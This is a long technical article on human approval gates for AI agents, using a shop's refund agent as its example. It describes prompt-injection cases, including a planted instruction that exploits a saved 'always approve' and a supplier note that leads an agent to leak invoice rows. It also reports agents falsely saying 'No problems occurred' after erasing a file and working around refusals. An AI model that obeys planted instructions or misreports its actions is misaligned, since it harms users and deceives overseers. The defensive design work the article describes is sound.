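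3. On Wednesday the reviewer rejects the email. The list now reads "approve, reject".
4. The node reruns and skips the refund question. The email question is now the first interrupt, so it receives "approve", and the rejected email goes out.

Putting only one question in each node avoids confusion over question order. If parallel branches pause at the same time, the application can match each answer to its question by ID rather than by order.

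The answer may also be in the wrong form, and LangGraph passes it through unchecked unless the developer supplies a typed schema. If a web form sends "false" as text, Python treats it as true, like any non-empty text, and a careless check would let the refund run.

### OpenAI returns the paused run as data

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer marks the refund tool as needing approval. The SDK checks for this mark before running the tool's code, so a pause never leaves the tool half finished.

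At the end of the model's turn, the toolkit returns the pending approvals and a RunState object, which holds the run's state. OpenAI's *Results and state* notes that the final answer may be empty at this point because the run hasn't finished. The application converts the RunState to text and stores it, and can then shut down. Once the reviewer decides, the application rebuilds the RunState, marks the call as approved or rejected, and runs the original agent from that state.

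If a reviewer double-clicks "approve", the application might start two processes from the same stored text, and both could send the refund. The application could also send the refund twice if it crashes after the first refund but before saving the new state, because the database still lists the refund as pending. The tool call's ID can again serve as the idempotency key, if the developer's refund code passes it to the payment service.

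A model can propose several calls in one turn, such as refunds to three customers. If the reviewer approves two but wants to ask a colleague about the third, OpenAI lets the application resume immediately. The two approved refunds go out, and the run pauses again for the third. The application must then replace the stored state, because the old copy lists all three refunds as unanswered.

Some calls shouldn't proceed separately. If the agent proposes cancelling a replacement kettle and refunding the original, approving only the refund could leave the customer with the money and a new kettle. OpenAI's toolkit can continue before every request has been answered, so the application has to hold such a pair until the reviewer has decided on both.

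Saved state can also expose secrets because it includes the application's context, which is whatever data the developer has attached to the run. A payment password in a saved RunState stays in the database and its backups after the process ends. OpenAI leaves out the keys for its tracing service by default and advises developers to keep other secrets out of the context. The shop can fetch the password again when the run resumes, since the toolkit accepts a fresh context then. Even without passwords, the saved messages need the same protection as the shop's other customer records because they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints.

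### Temporal replays a recorded history

A durable workflow engine keeps a log of what a program has done and uses it to restore the program's state after an interruption. Temporal, one such engine, divides a program into workflow code, which determines what happens next, and activities, which interact with external systems. For the shop's agent, calling the model, reading the order and sending the refund would all be activities.

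Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* shows how this works with a pizza order that survives a crash. The refund agent would go through the same process:

1. The workflow requests a call to the model. A process called a worker makes the call, and Temporal's server records the result, a proposed refund of $62.
2. The workflow reaches a line that waits for a signal, which is a message from outside. The worker stops working on the run and can take on others.
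3. On Thursday the reviewer's decision arrives as a signal, and the server adds it to the history.
4. A worker, possibly on another machine, runs the workflow code from the beginning. When the code requests the model call, Temporal supplies the recorded result without calling the model.
5. The code passes the wait, because the decision is in the history. The refund has no entry yet, so the worker sends it.

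Temporal reruns code, as LangGraph does, but doesn't repeat completed activities. A $10 refund issued on Monday before the wait wouldn't go out again when the run resumes on Thursday. The model's earlier output can't change during the replay either, because the worker doesn't call the model again.

An activity can still run twice if the worker crashes before the server records the result. Phillip, in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, recommends an idempotency key made from the workflow ID and step name.

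Replay works only if the workflow code makes the same requests in the same order as before. In an example from Temporal, a report program uses a random number to decide whether to wait four hours before continuing. The first time, it gets 84 and waits. During replay it gets 14 and skips the wait, so its next request doesn't match the history and the replay fails. By default, Temporal keeps retrying instead of ending the run. An approved refund could sit unsent while the reviewer assumes the customer has the money, so the shop needs an alert for approved actions that haven't run.

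Temporal also limits the history to 51,200 entries and 50 MB. Phillip estimates that one approval with reminders creates 40 to 80 entries. An agent is more likely to reach the size limit, because it sends a long conversation to the model at every step. If each call added 100 KB, 500 calls would fill the history, and Temporal would terminate the run. The workflow can continue with a fresh history before that happens, but the developer has to carry over the state, including any pending approval.

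Cloudflare offers a similar gate that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. For a small shop, a database and OpenAI's RunState may be enough if the developer adds protection against duplicates. Temporal handles more of the recovery, but it requires a separate server and has stricter rules for writing code. Temporal's advantage grows when a run pauses many times or has many steps that would be costly to repeat.

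### When the code changes during the wait

A run that pauses for three days may resume under different code from the code that started it.

| Design | What a change can break | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The new version of a node may ask its questions in a different order and receive the wrong answers | One question per node |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | The new code may not read the old state correctly, or may lack an agent with the saved name | Save a version number with the state, and keep the old version of the toolkit installed beside the new one |
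| Temporal | The new code may make requests that don't match the history, so the replay fails | Keep the old steps for old runs |

Temporal's *Versioning* describes two ways to keep the old steps. The developer can add a branch, called a patch, that sends old runs through the old code and new runs through the new code, then remove it once no old runs remain. Or the developer can keep workers with the old version running and assign each run to the version it started with. Temporal's *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* explains that patches accumulate when runs last for weeks or years, which makes the code hard to follow. Developers can also replay saved histories against new code before releasing it. Replaying is worth doing for an agent because, as Temporal's *Safe deployments with Temporal Worker Versioning on Kubernetes* notes, resetting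 a broken run to an earlier point throws away model calls already paid for.

If an approval gate's rules are part of the versioned code, a run that stays on old code also keeps the old rules. Suppose the shop discovers a fraud on Tuesday and bans refunds to recently changed addresses. A run that began on Monday wouldn't apply the ban. The shop should keep the gate's rules outside the versioned code and check the current ones immediately before the refund.

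### A refund approved on Thursday

A run can resume without a technical fault and still do the wrong thing. For example, on Monday an agent proposes refunding a customer $62 for a cracked kettle. On Tuesday the customer phones, and an employee sends a replacement. On Thursday the reviewer opens Monday's request, sees a photo of the cracked kettle and approves the refund, so the customer gets both a new kettle and the money.

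The gate needs several checks between the approval and the refund, because no single check catches every way a late answer can be wrong.

The gate should check that a decision belongs to the pending request. Temporal's *Approval Pattern* warns that a signal may occasionally arrive twice. If the workflow accepts any decision, a duplicate of the refund's approval could approve the run's next request, an email. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, each decision carries a request ID, and the workflow ignores a decision whose ID doesn't match the pending request. The gate should also check that the person who answered has authority to approve refunds.

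**Is this the exact action that the reviewer approved?** A program can check this with a digest, a short code calculated from some data. Any change to the data produces a different digest. The gate might calculate one from this line when it creates the request:

```
{"amount":6200,"card":"original","currency":"USD","order":4417,"request":"r-381","tool":"refund"}
```

The system stores the digest with the reviewer's decision. Just before the refund, it calculates the digest again from the call that is about to run, and stops if the two differ. The fields need a fixed order and format, because "62" and "62.00" would produce different digests for the same amount. If the reviewer edits the refund to $31, the system has to calculate the digest from the edited call.

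The digest must cover what the action will do. In Caldeira's demonstration, an agent asks permission to run a script on a database, and the approval is tied to the database and the script's file name. Someone who changed the script but kept its name could run different commands under the same approval. The shop would make the same mistake if it tied the approval of an email to a draft number instead of the recipient and the text.

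Someone who can change both the call and the stored digest can make them match, so the digest won't reveal that the saved state was altered. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that asks a user to confirm the deletion of three files. The server gives its saved state to the user's software, which is supposed to return it unchanged with the answer. A malicious program changes "step 1" to "step 2" and replaces the three files with a system file. The server then skips the confirmation and deletes a file the user never saw.

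The usual defence is to sign the state with a secret only the server has, so it can detect any change. Signing became important for the Model Context Protocol in its July 2026 version, when servers stopped holding connections open for an answer and began handing their saved state to the client. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to protect the state from tampering whenever it affects permissions. It also recommends that the state include the user's identity, a short expiry time, and a digest of the original request's important parameters.

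**Is the approval still recent?** The shop needs separate time limits for the request and the approval. The reviewer might have two working days to answer, but once they approve, the refund should run within minutes. If a technical fault delays it for a day, the shop should get a new approval. The right limits depend on how quickly the facts change. A currency trade may need a new request after a minute, while a decision to delete an old archive could stay valid for a week.

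The signed state in Caldeira's demonstration expires after five minutes, which is too short for most reviewers at the shop. An agent that needs a longer pause could ask for approval before it contacts the server. If the server then requires its own confirmation, the agent's software can reuse the reviewer's answer only when the new request's digest matches that of the approved request.

An unexpired, correctly signed approval can still be used twice unless the system records its first use. The Model Context Protocol leaves that record to the server. The shop's database can change an approval from "approved" to "in progress" in a single operation that succeeds only once. The process that makes the change sends the refund, and any other process that attempts it stops. If the first process crashes, the shop can retry the refund with the same idempotency key.

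**Have the facts changed?** If the shop allowed three days for an answer, the refund could pass every check so far on Thursday. The request and the arguments match, nobody has altered or used the approval, and the reviewer has only just given it. But the replacement kettle appears only in the order record. LangChain recommends reading outside information again after a long wait and before any change that depends on it. If the gate finds the replacement, it should cancel the refund and make a new request with the new facts.

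A shorter deadline wouldn't solve this problem, since an employee could send a replacement ten minutes after the agent makes its request. But the gate shouldn't require a new approval after every change to the order. If it did so for a new tracking number, reviewers would get more requests and no extra protection. For a refund, the gate could check whether the amount already refunded, the status of any replacement, or the status of the card has changed since the request.

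Re-reading leaves a gap of perhaps a fraction of a second in which another employee could still act. If the order system can lock the order while the refund runs, the shop should use that feature. The model also needs the new information, because its saved messages describe the order as it was on Monday. Otherwise it might write to the customer as though the replacement didn't exist.

### The European rule for payments

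Banks already tie approvals to exact actions. When a customer in the European Union pays online, the bank may have to check at least two things, such as a password and possession of a phone. These checks produce an authentication code. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the EU's 2018 regulation on payment security, sets out what the code must do.

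The bank may accept each code only once. For a remote payment, the customer must see the amount and the recipient, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. It prevents a thief from getting a customer to approve €20 for a bookshop and then using the code to send €2,000 elsewhere.

Sometimes the final amount of a payment isn't known in advance, as when a supermarket weighs vegetables after the customer has paid online. The European Banking Federation, an industry association, asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether the final amount could be higher if the customer had agreed to reasonable changes. It argued that a second check would inconvenience customers without making the payment safer. The EBA answered in *Dynamic linking* that for a card payment of this kind, an equal or lower amount can go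 through, but a higher one must be checked again or refused.

The shop can use this rule for refunds. A reviewer could approve up to $62 on order 4417, and if an employee has meanwhile refunded $20, the agent can send the remaining $42 without asking again. But a designer has to decide whether an increase or a decrease is harmful. For an agent that sells the shop's old stock, the dangerous change is a lower price.

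The payment rule is weaker for batches. The code has to match the total and the recipients, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require it to match each recipient's amount. An approval for 40 refunds should include every amount, or an error could move $50 from one customer to another without changing the total.

The regulation also leaves the technical method open. Someone asked the EBA whether the code could use only the digits of an account number, since some security devices can't accept letters. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* permits a code that includes part of the account number or none of it, as long as the result meets the requirements. It is useful to judge an approval gate by its result too. A digest is one way to invalidate an approval when the action changes, and the test is whether the refund stops when the amount or the card is changed after approval.

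The rule applies to payments, not to AI agents in general, and the EU is replacing the law behind it. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has scheduled a vote for 14 December 2026 and that most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for a response unless the application sets a deadline. Temporal lists a missing deadline among the common mistakes in approval systems, since the reviewer may never respond. Temporal's timers survive restarts, so a deadline on Wednesday still takes effect even if the worker was offline on Tuesday.

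The gate should block a dangerous action if no one answers the approval request. In its advice on cybersecurity agents, OpenAI tells developers to do this whenever the review times out or becomes unavailable. If the gate approved unanswered requests, an attacker could flood the queue and wait for the deadline.

In Phillip's guide, the software sends reminders, passes the request to a backup reviewer after the first deadline, and rejects it only if the backup doesn't answer either. In the guide's example settings, the first reminder and the first deadline both come after 24 hours, so the reviewer gets no useful warning. A reminder after eight hours would leave time to act.

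Refusing can cause harm. A customer may be waiting for money the shop owes, or the agent may have already cancelled one order and need approval to place another. The designer should decide in advance what state the task can safely stay in and who takes over. The shop could turn an unanswered refund request into an ordinary support ticket for an employee.

The model should also receive an accurate reason. If the software reports a timeout as a rejection, the agent may tell the customer that the shop refused the refund. A message such as "no reviewer answered, and an employee will follow up" avoids that and gives the agent no reason to look for another way to send the money.

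A reviewer may still click "approve" after the deadline. If the approval page sends the decision as a Temporal signal, it gets no result back showing whether the workflow accepted it, so the reviewer could believe that the refund went through. Temporal suggests an update, which returns a result, if the reviewer needs immediate confirmation. The page can then show that the request has expired and open a new one.

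### "Always approve" in saved state

OpenAI's toolkit lets an application approve one tool call or all calls to that tool for the rest of the run. The broader approval is stored in the RunState, so it still applies after the application saves and reloads the run. This is convenient in a ten-minute session but risky in a run that lasts weeks.

Suppose the reviewer approves the $62 refund on Monday and selects "always approve" to avoid a second request about the same customer. The run then pauses because the agent needs approval for an email. When it resumes on Thursday, the agent reads a new message containing a planted instruction to refund a $400 order that the customer never complained about. The shop's rules require approval for such a refund, but the saved approval covers every call to the refund tool, so the agent issues the refund without asking.

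A deny rule inside the refund tool would still block a refund to a different card, because the saved approval only determines whether a reviewer is asked. The refunds at risk are the ones the shop wanted a person to judge. A digest wouldn't protect them, because the reviewer's approval wasn't tied to any particular refund.

The shop could remove the option for refunds and emails, where the arguments determine whether an action is safe or harmful. If reviewers need a broader permission than a single approval, the application can store its own, such as "refunds on order 4417, up to $62 in total, until 6 pm today", and check it before each call. It should also start a new run for each complaint, so that a permission given for one customer can't carry over to the next.

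## What to show the reviewer

Reviewers can't reject a bad action if the request doesn't show what is bad about it. Coding agents often show a command without its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the script contains, though the command looks like a routine installation step. In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked the user to approve a dense chain of shell code to replace one word in a file. It also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any file the agent can reach.

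Both examples come from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The researchers judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't reveal what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

People write such reports after something goes wrong, so the counts don't show how often an uninformative request leads to harm. A clearer request also couldn't have helped a user who had turned requests off. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to turn them off. This is plausible, but damage reports rarely show why someone changed a setting.

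For files, software can show the reviewer the effects of an agent's actions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area and lists what the agent modified, deleted or renamed. The changes become permanent only when the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect their own changes found and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, so only the user could catch them.

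A refund doesn't allow this, because the shop can't send money provisionally and look at the result. The request has to describe the effect in advance.

### When every step is allowed

Sometimes even an accurate description of the next action isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".
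2. While working, the agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions.
3. The agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who sees only the last request has no reason to reject it. To see the problem, the reviewer has to compare the file's contents with the user's instruction.

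A complete log would include the copying step, but the reviewer would have to find it among the other entries and work out that it matters. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection for the reviewer. It follows four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original instruction, "summary totals only", so the reviewer doesn't rely on memory.
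- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the software's own record instead of the agent's description, and the approval covers only those details.
- **Combine the steps into one effect.** A sentence above the buttons explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor.
- **Make every claim checkable.** The screen highlights the events behind that sentence, and the reviewer can open them. If part of the record is missing, the screen shows the gap.

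The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction. The description of the effect would be clearer with the wording "contains 200 individual invoice rows" than with a statement about where the file came from, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from raw invoice rows.

### Tracking what a file came from

To write that sentence, the software needs to know each file's history. A recorder logs every call the agent makes, with its actual arguments and effects. When the agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the software gives the new file the combined history of all of them:

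*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Here *L* is the set of sources behind a file. If the agent copies report.csv to summary.csv, the history of the copy still includes the raw invoices. The method is deliberately cautious and keeps an input in the history even if the agent used nothing from it.

Before an action runs, the software works out the action's effect and gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is *unknown* if the history is incomplete, *violation* if the history is complete and the effect breaks the user's instruction, and *allowed* otherwise. Because the software checks for completeness first, it never treats missing evidence as a sign of safety.

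Hossain and colleagues tested this software separately from the screen. Of 120 violations, it flagged 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It also wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. It caught 69 of the 80 violations spread over several steps when it had file histories, compared with 48 when it didn't.

The results depend on a full record. When the researchers removed part of it, the software caught only 51 of the 80. A company would have the same problem if its agent could act through routes the recorder doesn't cover, and its reviewers would see a reassuring screen for some actions that should worry them.

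### Does the ledger help people decide?

In the user study, 80 people each judged 12 requests. Each person used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The first interface was the conventional request, which had the 45% catch rate reported earlier.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
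|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the call's arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | The arguments, the user's instruction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

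The ledger reduced approvals of unsafe actions by 30.8 percentage points compared with the conventional request, but 22.5 of those points came from the extra facts in the log.

It is unclear whether organising the facts helps reviewers further. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as task length, people with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions than people with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. A designer who can't build file tracking can still expect a benefit from showing the arguments, the user's instruction and the earlier steps.

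The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and the same number with the log, though 30 decisions per interface are too few to be sure. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that passed through several others, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

Extra detail also has drawbacks. The median decision took twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional request, and people rejected 14.2% of legitimate actions instead of 8.3%. If one request in 1,000 were bad and these rates still held, each catch would take about 12 hours of reading, modestly more than the ten hours calculated earlier for the conventional request. But wrongful rejections would rise from about 83 to about 142 per 1,000 requests, which could matter more to the shop's customers than the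 reading time does to its staff.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A better-organised screen can also make people more confident in wrong decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

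In the first study, people supervised the agent with its usual display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping cart, but the browser had added only two.

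The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks, asking people whether the agent's answer was right. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, along with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is only suggestive.

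People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because a step can go wrong even in a sensible sequence. Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. One also valued the checklist for showing what the agent could not find.

The final study compared the usual display with a new one that linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant evidence.

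| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the usual display. So with the new display, participants found errors faster but didn't find more of them, and were more confident about the ones they missed. With so few participants, the changes in time and confidence are uncertain too.

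Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green check marks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green mark beside it. The ledger avoids this by relying on recorded events and leaving the verdict to the reviewer. People's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log, but the two studies differ too much to attribute the improvement to any one feature.

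This is a reason to be careful with reassuring symbols on an approval screen. A green mark beside "amount matches the order" is safe if code has compared the two numbers, but one beside "customer is entitled to a refund" would make a model's opinion look like a completed check.

### Should the agent explain itself?

An agent can easily add a reason to each request, and there is some evidence that reasons help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's suggested answer in front of them. When the suggestion was wrong, people who also saw a model's explanation recovered from the error 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the suggestion. They also agreed with correct suggestions more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%).

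An LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text and find the flaw. But when an agent justifies a refund by saying "the customer received damaged goods", the reviewer can check this only if the customer's message is on the screen.

People may be more willing to approve a request when it comes with a reason, even one they can't check. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 Android users for 30 days on their own phones. Users denied 15.4% of app permission requests that came without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as country and attitudes to privacy. Yet an earlier analysis of about 83,000 apps, which the paper cites, found that a significant proportion of the stated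 purposes were incorrect.

Wording alone can change the decision. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) showed 960 people permission requests worded in different ways. People were less likely to allow access when a request said "we would like" than when it used an impersonal phrase such as "permission is needed". Specific reasons made them feel better informed, although the screen gave them no way to check whether those reasons were true.

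Unlike an app's developer, who at least knows what the app does, an agent may be wrong about what it has done. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how it reacted, and it gave a false account in 11%. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may also repeat the attacker's justification as its own.

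In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

The screen should still show the agent's explanation, but below the recorded facts and labelled as unverified. The explanation should be short and focus on what the agent assumed and what it couldn't find. A reviewer can then check it against the records, and a wrong assumption may reveal the agent's mistake. None of these studies compared approval requests with and without an agent's explanation, so this advice is a judgement from indirect evidence.

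### Two screens for the same refund

Suppose a customer bought two kettles for $62 each and writes, "One of my kettles arrived cracked. Please refund it." The agent misreads the message and proposes refunding the whole order. A bad screen might look like this:

```
issue_refund(order_id=4602, amount=12400, to="original")
Reason: The customer received damaged goods. A full
refund is in line with our returns policy.

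[Approve]   [Always approve]   [Reject]
```

Everything on this screen except the reason comes directly from the call, and the reason sounds sensible. But the amount is in cents, and the screen doesn't show that the order contained two kettles or that the customer complained about only one. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to open the order and the message separately, and many won't. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they skim requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

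A good screen would show the following, from top to bottom:

- **The action.** "Refund $124.00 to the card that paid for order 4602. The shop can't recall this payment."
- **What the customer asked for.** The customer's message, quoted in full.
- **The effect.** "This refunds both kettles in the order, at $62 each. The customer has had no other refunds this month."
- **The evidence.** Links to the order and payment records, with the time the software last read them, and a note that the customer sent no photo.
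- **The agent's explanation, marked "not verified".** "I assumed that both kettles were damaged because they arrived in the same box."
- **The possible answers.** "Refund $124", "Change the amount", "Reject this refund" and "Reject any refund on this order".

The reviewer can now see "one of my kettles" directly above "both kettles" and change the amount to $62. Ordinary code can fill in the action, the effect and the evidence from the call and the shop's records. A planted instruction might lead the agent to propose a bad refund, but it couldn't change how the screen describes the refund.

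Two details follow suggestions from Salerno and colleagues. They recommend showing whether an action can be undone, because practitioners consider this when they decide, and letting users either refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. One of their interviewees refused several requests from an agent, then watched it continue by another route without knowing whether it was still respecting the refusals. "Reject any refund on this order" should therefore also set a rule in the gate, so that the agent can't propose a $123 refund next.

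The shop could add a warning when code finds a discrepancy, such as a refund larger than the price of the damaged item recorded by an employee. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed. But the shop shouldn't show a warning on every refund, or reviewers will learn to ignore it.

For an email, the description of the effect should show the reviewer the recipient and the full text, with a mark beside any personal detail that came from another customer's record. Without the mark, another customer's address would look just like the recipient's own. To add these marks, the software has to track where the agent got each detail, much as the ledger does for files.

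## Settling requests in advance with rules and sandboxes

A better approval screen takes longer to read, so it works best when reviewers see few requests. Designers have four ways to remove a request before anyone sees it.

- **Withhold the permission.** If the shop's agent never needs to change a stored card, it shouldn't have a tool or a password that can.
- **Isolate the agent.** The agent can run scripts freely in an environment that holds nothing valuable and has no route out.
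- **Make the action reversible.** A mistake then costs little, so nobody has to approve the action first.
- **Write a standing rule.** This is an instruction set in advance that allows, denies or asks about a class of actions.

Withholding a permission is the most dependable option, because even an attacker who controls the model can't use a permission the agent lacks. The same approach can narrow a permission the agent needs. In the web version of Claude Code, for example, the agent has only a limited credential for the code-hosting service. A separate program checks which branch the agent is changing before it attaches the user's real password. The shop could keep its payment password in a similar program that sends refunds only to the original card.

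Refunds are hard to reverse, but the shop can delay them. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action. If nobody watches the countdown, the action goes through as it would under an allow rule, only later. But if the shop holds small refunds for two hours and notices that the fifth is fraudulent, it can cancel any still waiting.

### What a sandbox removes

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits the files a program can change and the network addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in internal use.

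Without a sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Code requests approval before most commands. A sandboxed command can run without approval, but it can change files only in the current working folder. Its network traffic must pass through a program outside the sandbox that allows approved sites and prompts the user about new ones. If a command can't run in the sandbox, the ordinary permission rules apply. Deny rules apply whether or not a command is sandboxed, and deleting a critical system folder still needs approval.

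The sandbox's limits on network access and file changes depend on each other. An agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one that could change any file could alter the system to escape the sandbox. The limits also cover any script or program that a command starts, so they hold even when the command's text doesn't reveal what it will do.

The 84% reduction is in the number of requests and doesn't measure safety. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees or tasks the figure covers, and coding suits a sandbox because much of the work happens in one folder. Still, a sandbox could help reviewers a lot. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad and needs access outside the sandbox. If the sandbox removes 840 harmless requests, the reviewer has to find one bad request among 160.

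### What a sandbox can't cover

Some actions are useful only because they affect the outside world. If the shop's sandbox blocks the payment service, the agent can't issue refunds, but if it allows the service, it also lets through refunds to the wrong customer. The shop's requests are mostly about refunds and emails, so a sandbox would remove few of them, though it would suit a script that sorts complaints into a spreadsheet.

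An approved connection can also leak data. Anthropic warns that any environment with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent can still damage a project folder it is allowed to change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised some of its designs after failures through outbound connections it had permitted. Anthropic still argues for fixed limits on files, networks and execution rather than relying only on permission requests or the model's own safeguards.

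A sandbox may also restrict less than its name suggests. The one built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, but not the agent's file-editing tools, hooks or connections to outside tool servers. A container or virtual machine that holds the whole program restricts all of these. Anthropic notes that even then, an agent that can edit Claude Code's settings could add permission rules that take effect in a later session outside the sandbox, so the shop should keep its rules where the agent can't write to them.

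### How allow rules grow too broad

Actions that have to leave the sandbox need either a reviewer or a standing rule, and the rule has to be enforced in code. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), coding agents given a written rules file still attempted forbidden requests in 2 of 45 runs, compared with 3 of 45 without the file. A software gate blocked every attempt.

A rule in code can still allow far more than its author intended. Suppose a developer is tired of approving the command that tests a program, `python run_tests.py`, and adds the rule `Bash(python:*)`. This allows every shell command that starts with "python". Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, so the rule also allows this:

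```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('customer_records')"
```

The command deletes a folder of customer records. A rule that denies `rm`, the usual deletion command, doesn't match it because the text starts with "python". Python code can also read passwords, contact websites and start other programs, so in practice the developer has allowed almost anything their own account can do.

Allowing only `python run_tests.py` is better, but if the agent can edit that file, it can add the same deletion to the file and run the approved command. To prevent this, the developer has to protect the file from changes or run the tests in a sandbox.

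Broad rules are common. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code as of June 2026:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a shell allow rule by hand | 49.5% |
| Those with a rule that allows any shell command | 5% |
| Others with an interpreter rule, such as the one for Python | 43% |
| Users who had ever bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
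| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% could run almost any command without an approval request, or nearly everyone who had written a rule. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of users could. Either way, the habit was spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic now ignores such rules while auto mode is on, because they would let commands skip the automatic reviewer.

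*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer broad rules in public code repositories. Of 2,660 agent setups, 67 (2.5%) had one in their settings, or 12.6% of those with a settings or hooks file. But public repositories contain what people choose to share, so these counts may miss rules that developers keep on their own machines.

The researchers' scanner also misclassified one kind of rule. The search command `find` has an option that runs other programs, so the scanner treated a rule allowing any `find` command as permission to run anything. But in Claude Code, such a rule doesn't approve that option or the one that deletes files. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. Kapner and colleagues had checked the scanner with a second program, which made the same error. The meaning of a rule depends on the product, as does the order in which rules are checked.

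### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan tested whether people without a software background could protect themselves better with standing rules. The study compared three ways of supervising the same simulated day, in which an agent took 11 actions that the user's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them. These 7 included the airport call and the public post described earlier, as well as buying travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

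One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model screened the actions first, allowing 8 and sending 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

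| | Approval of every action | Model screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
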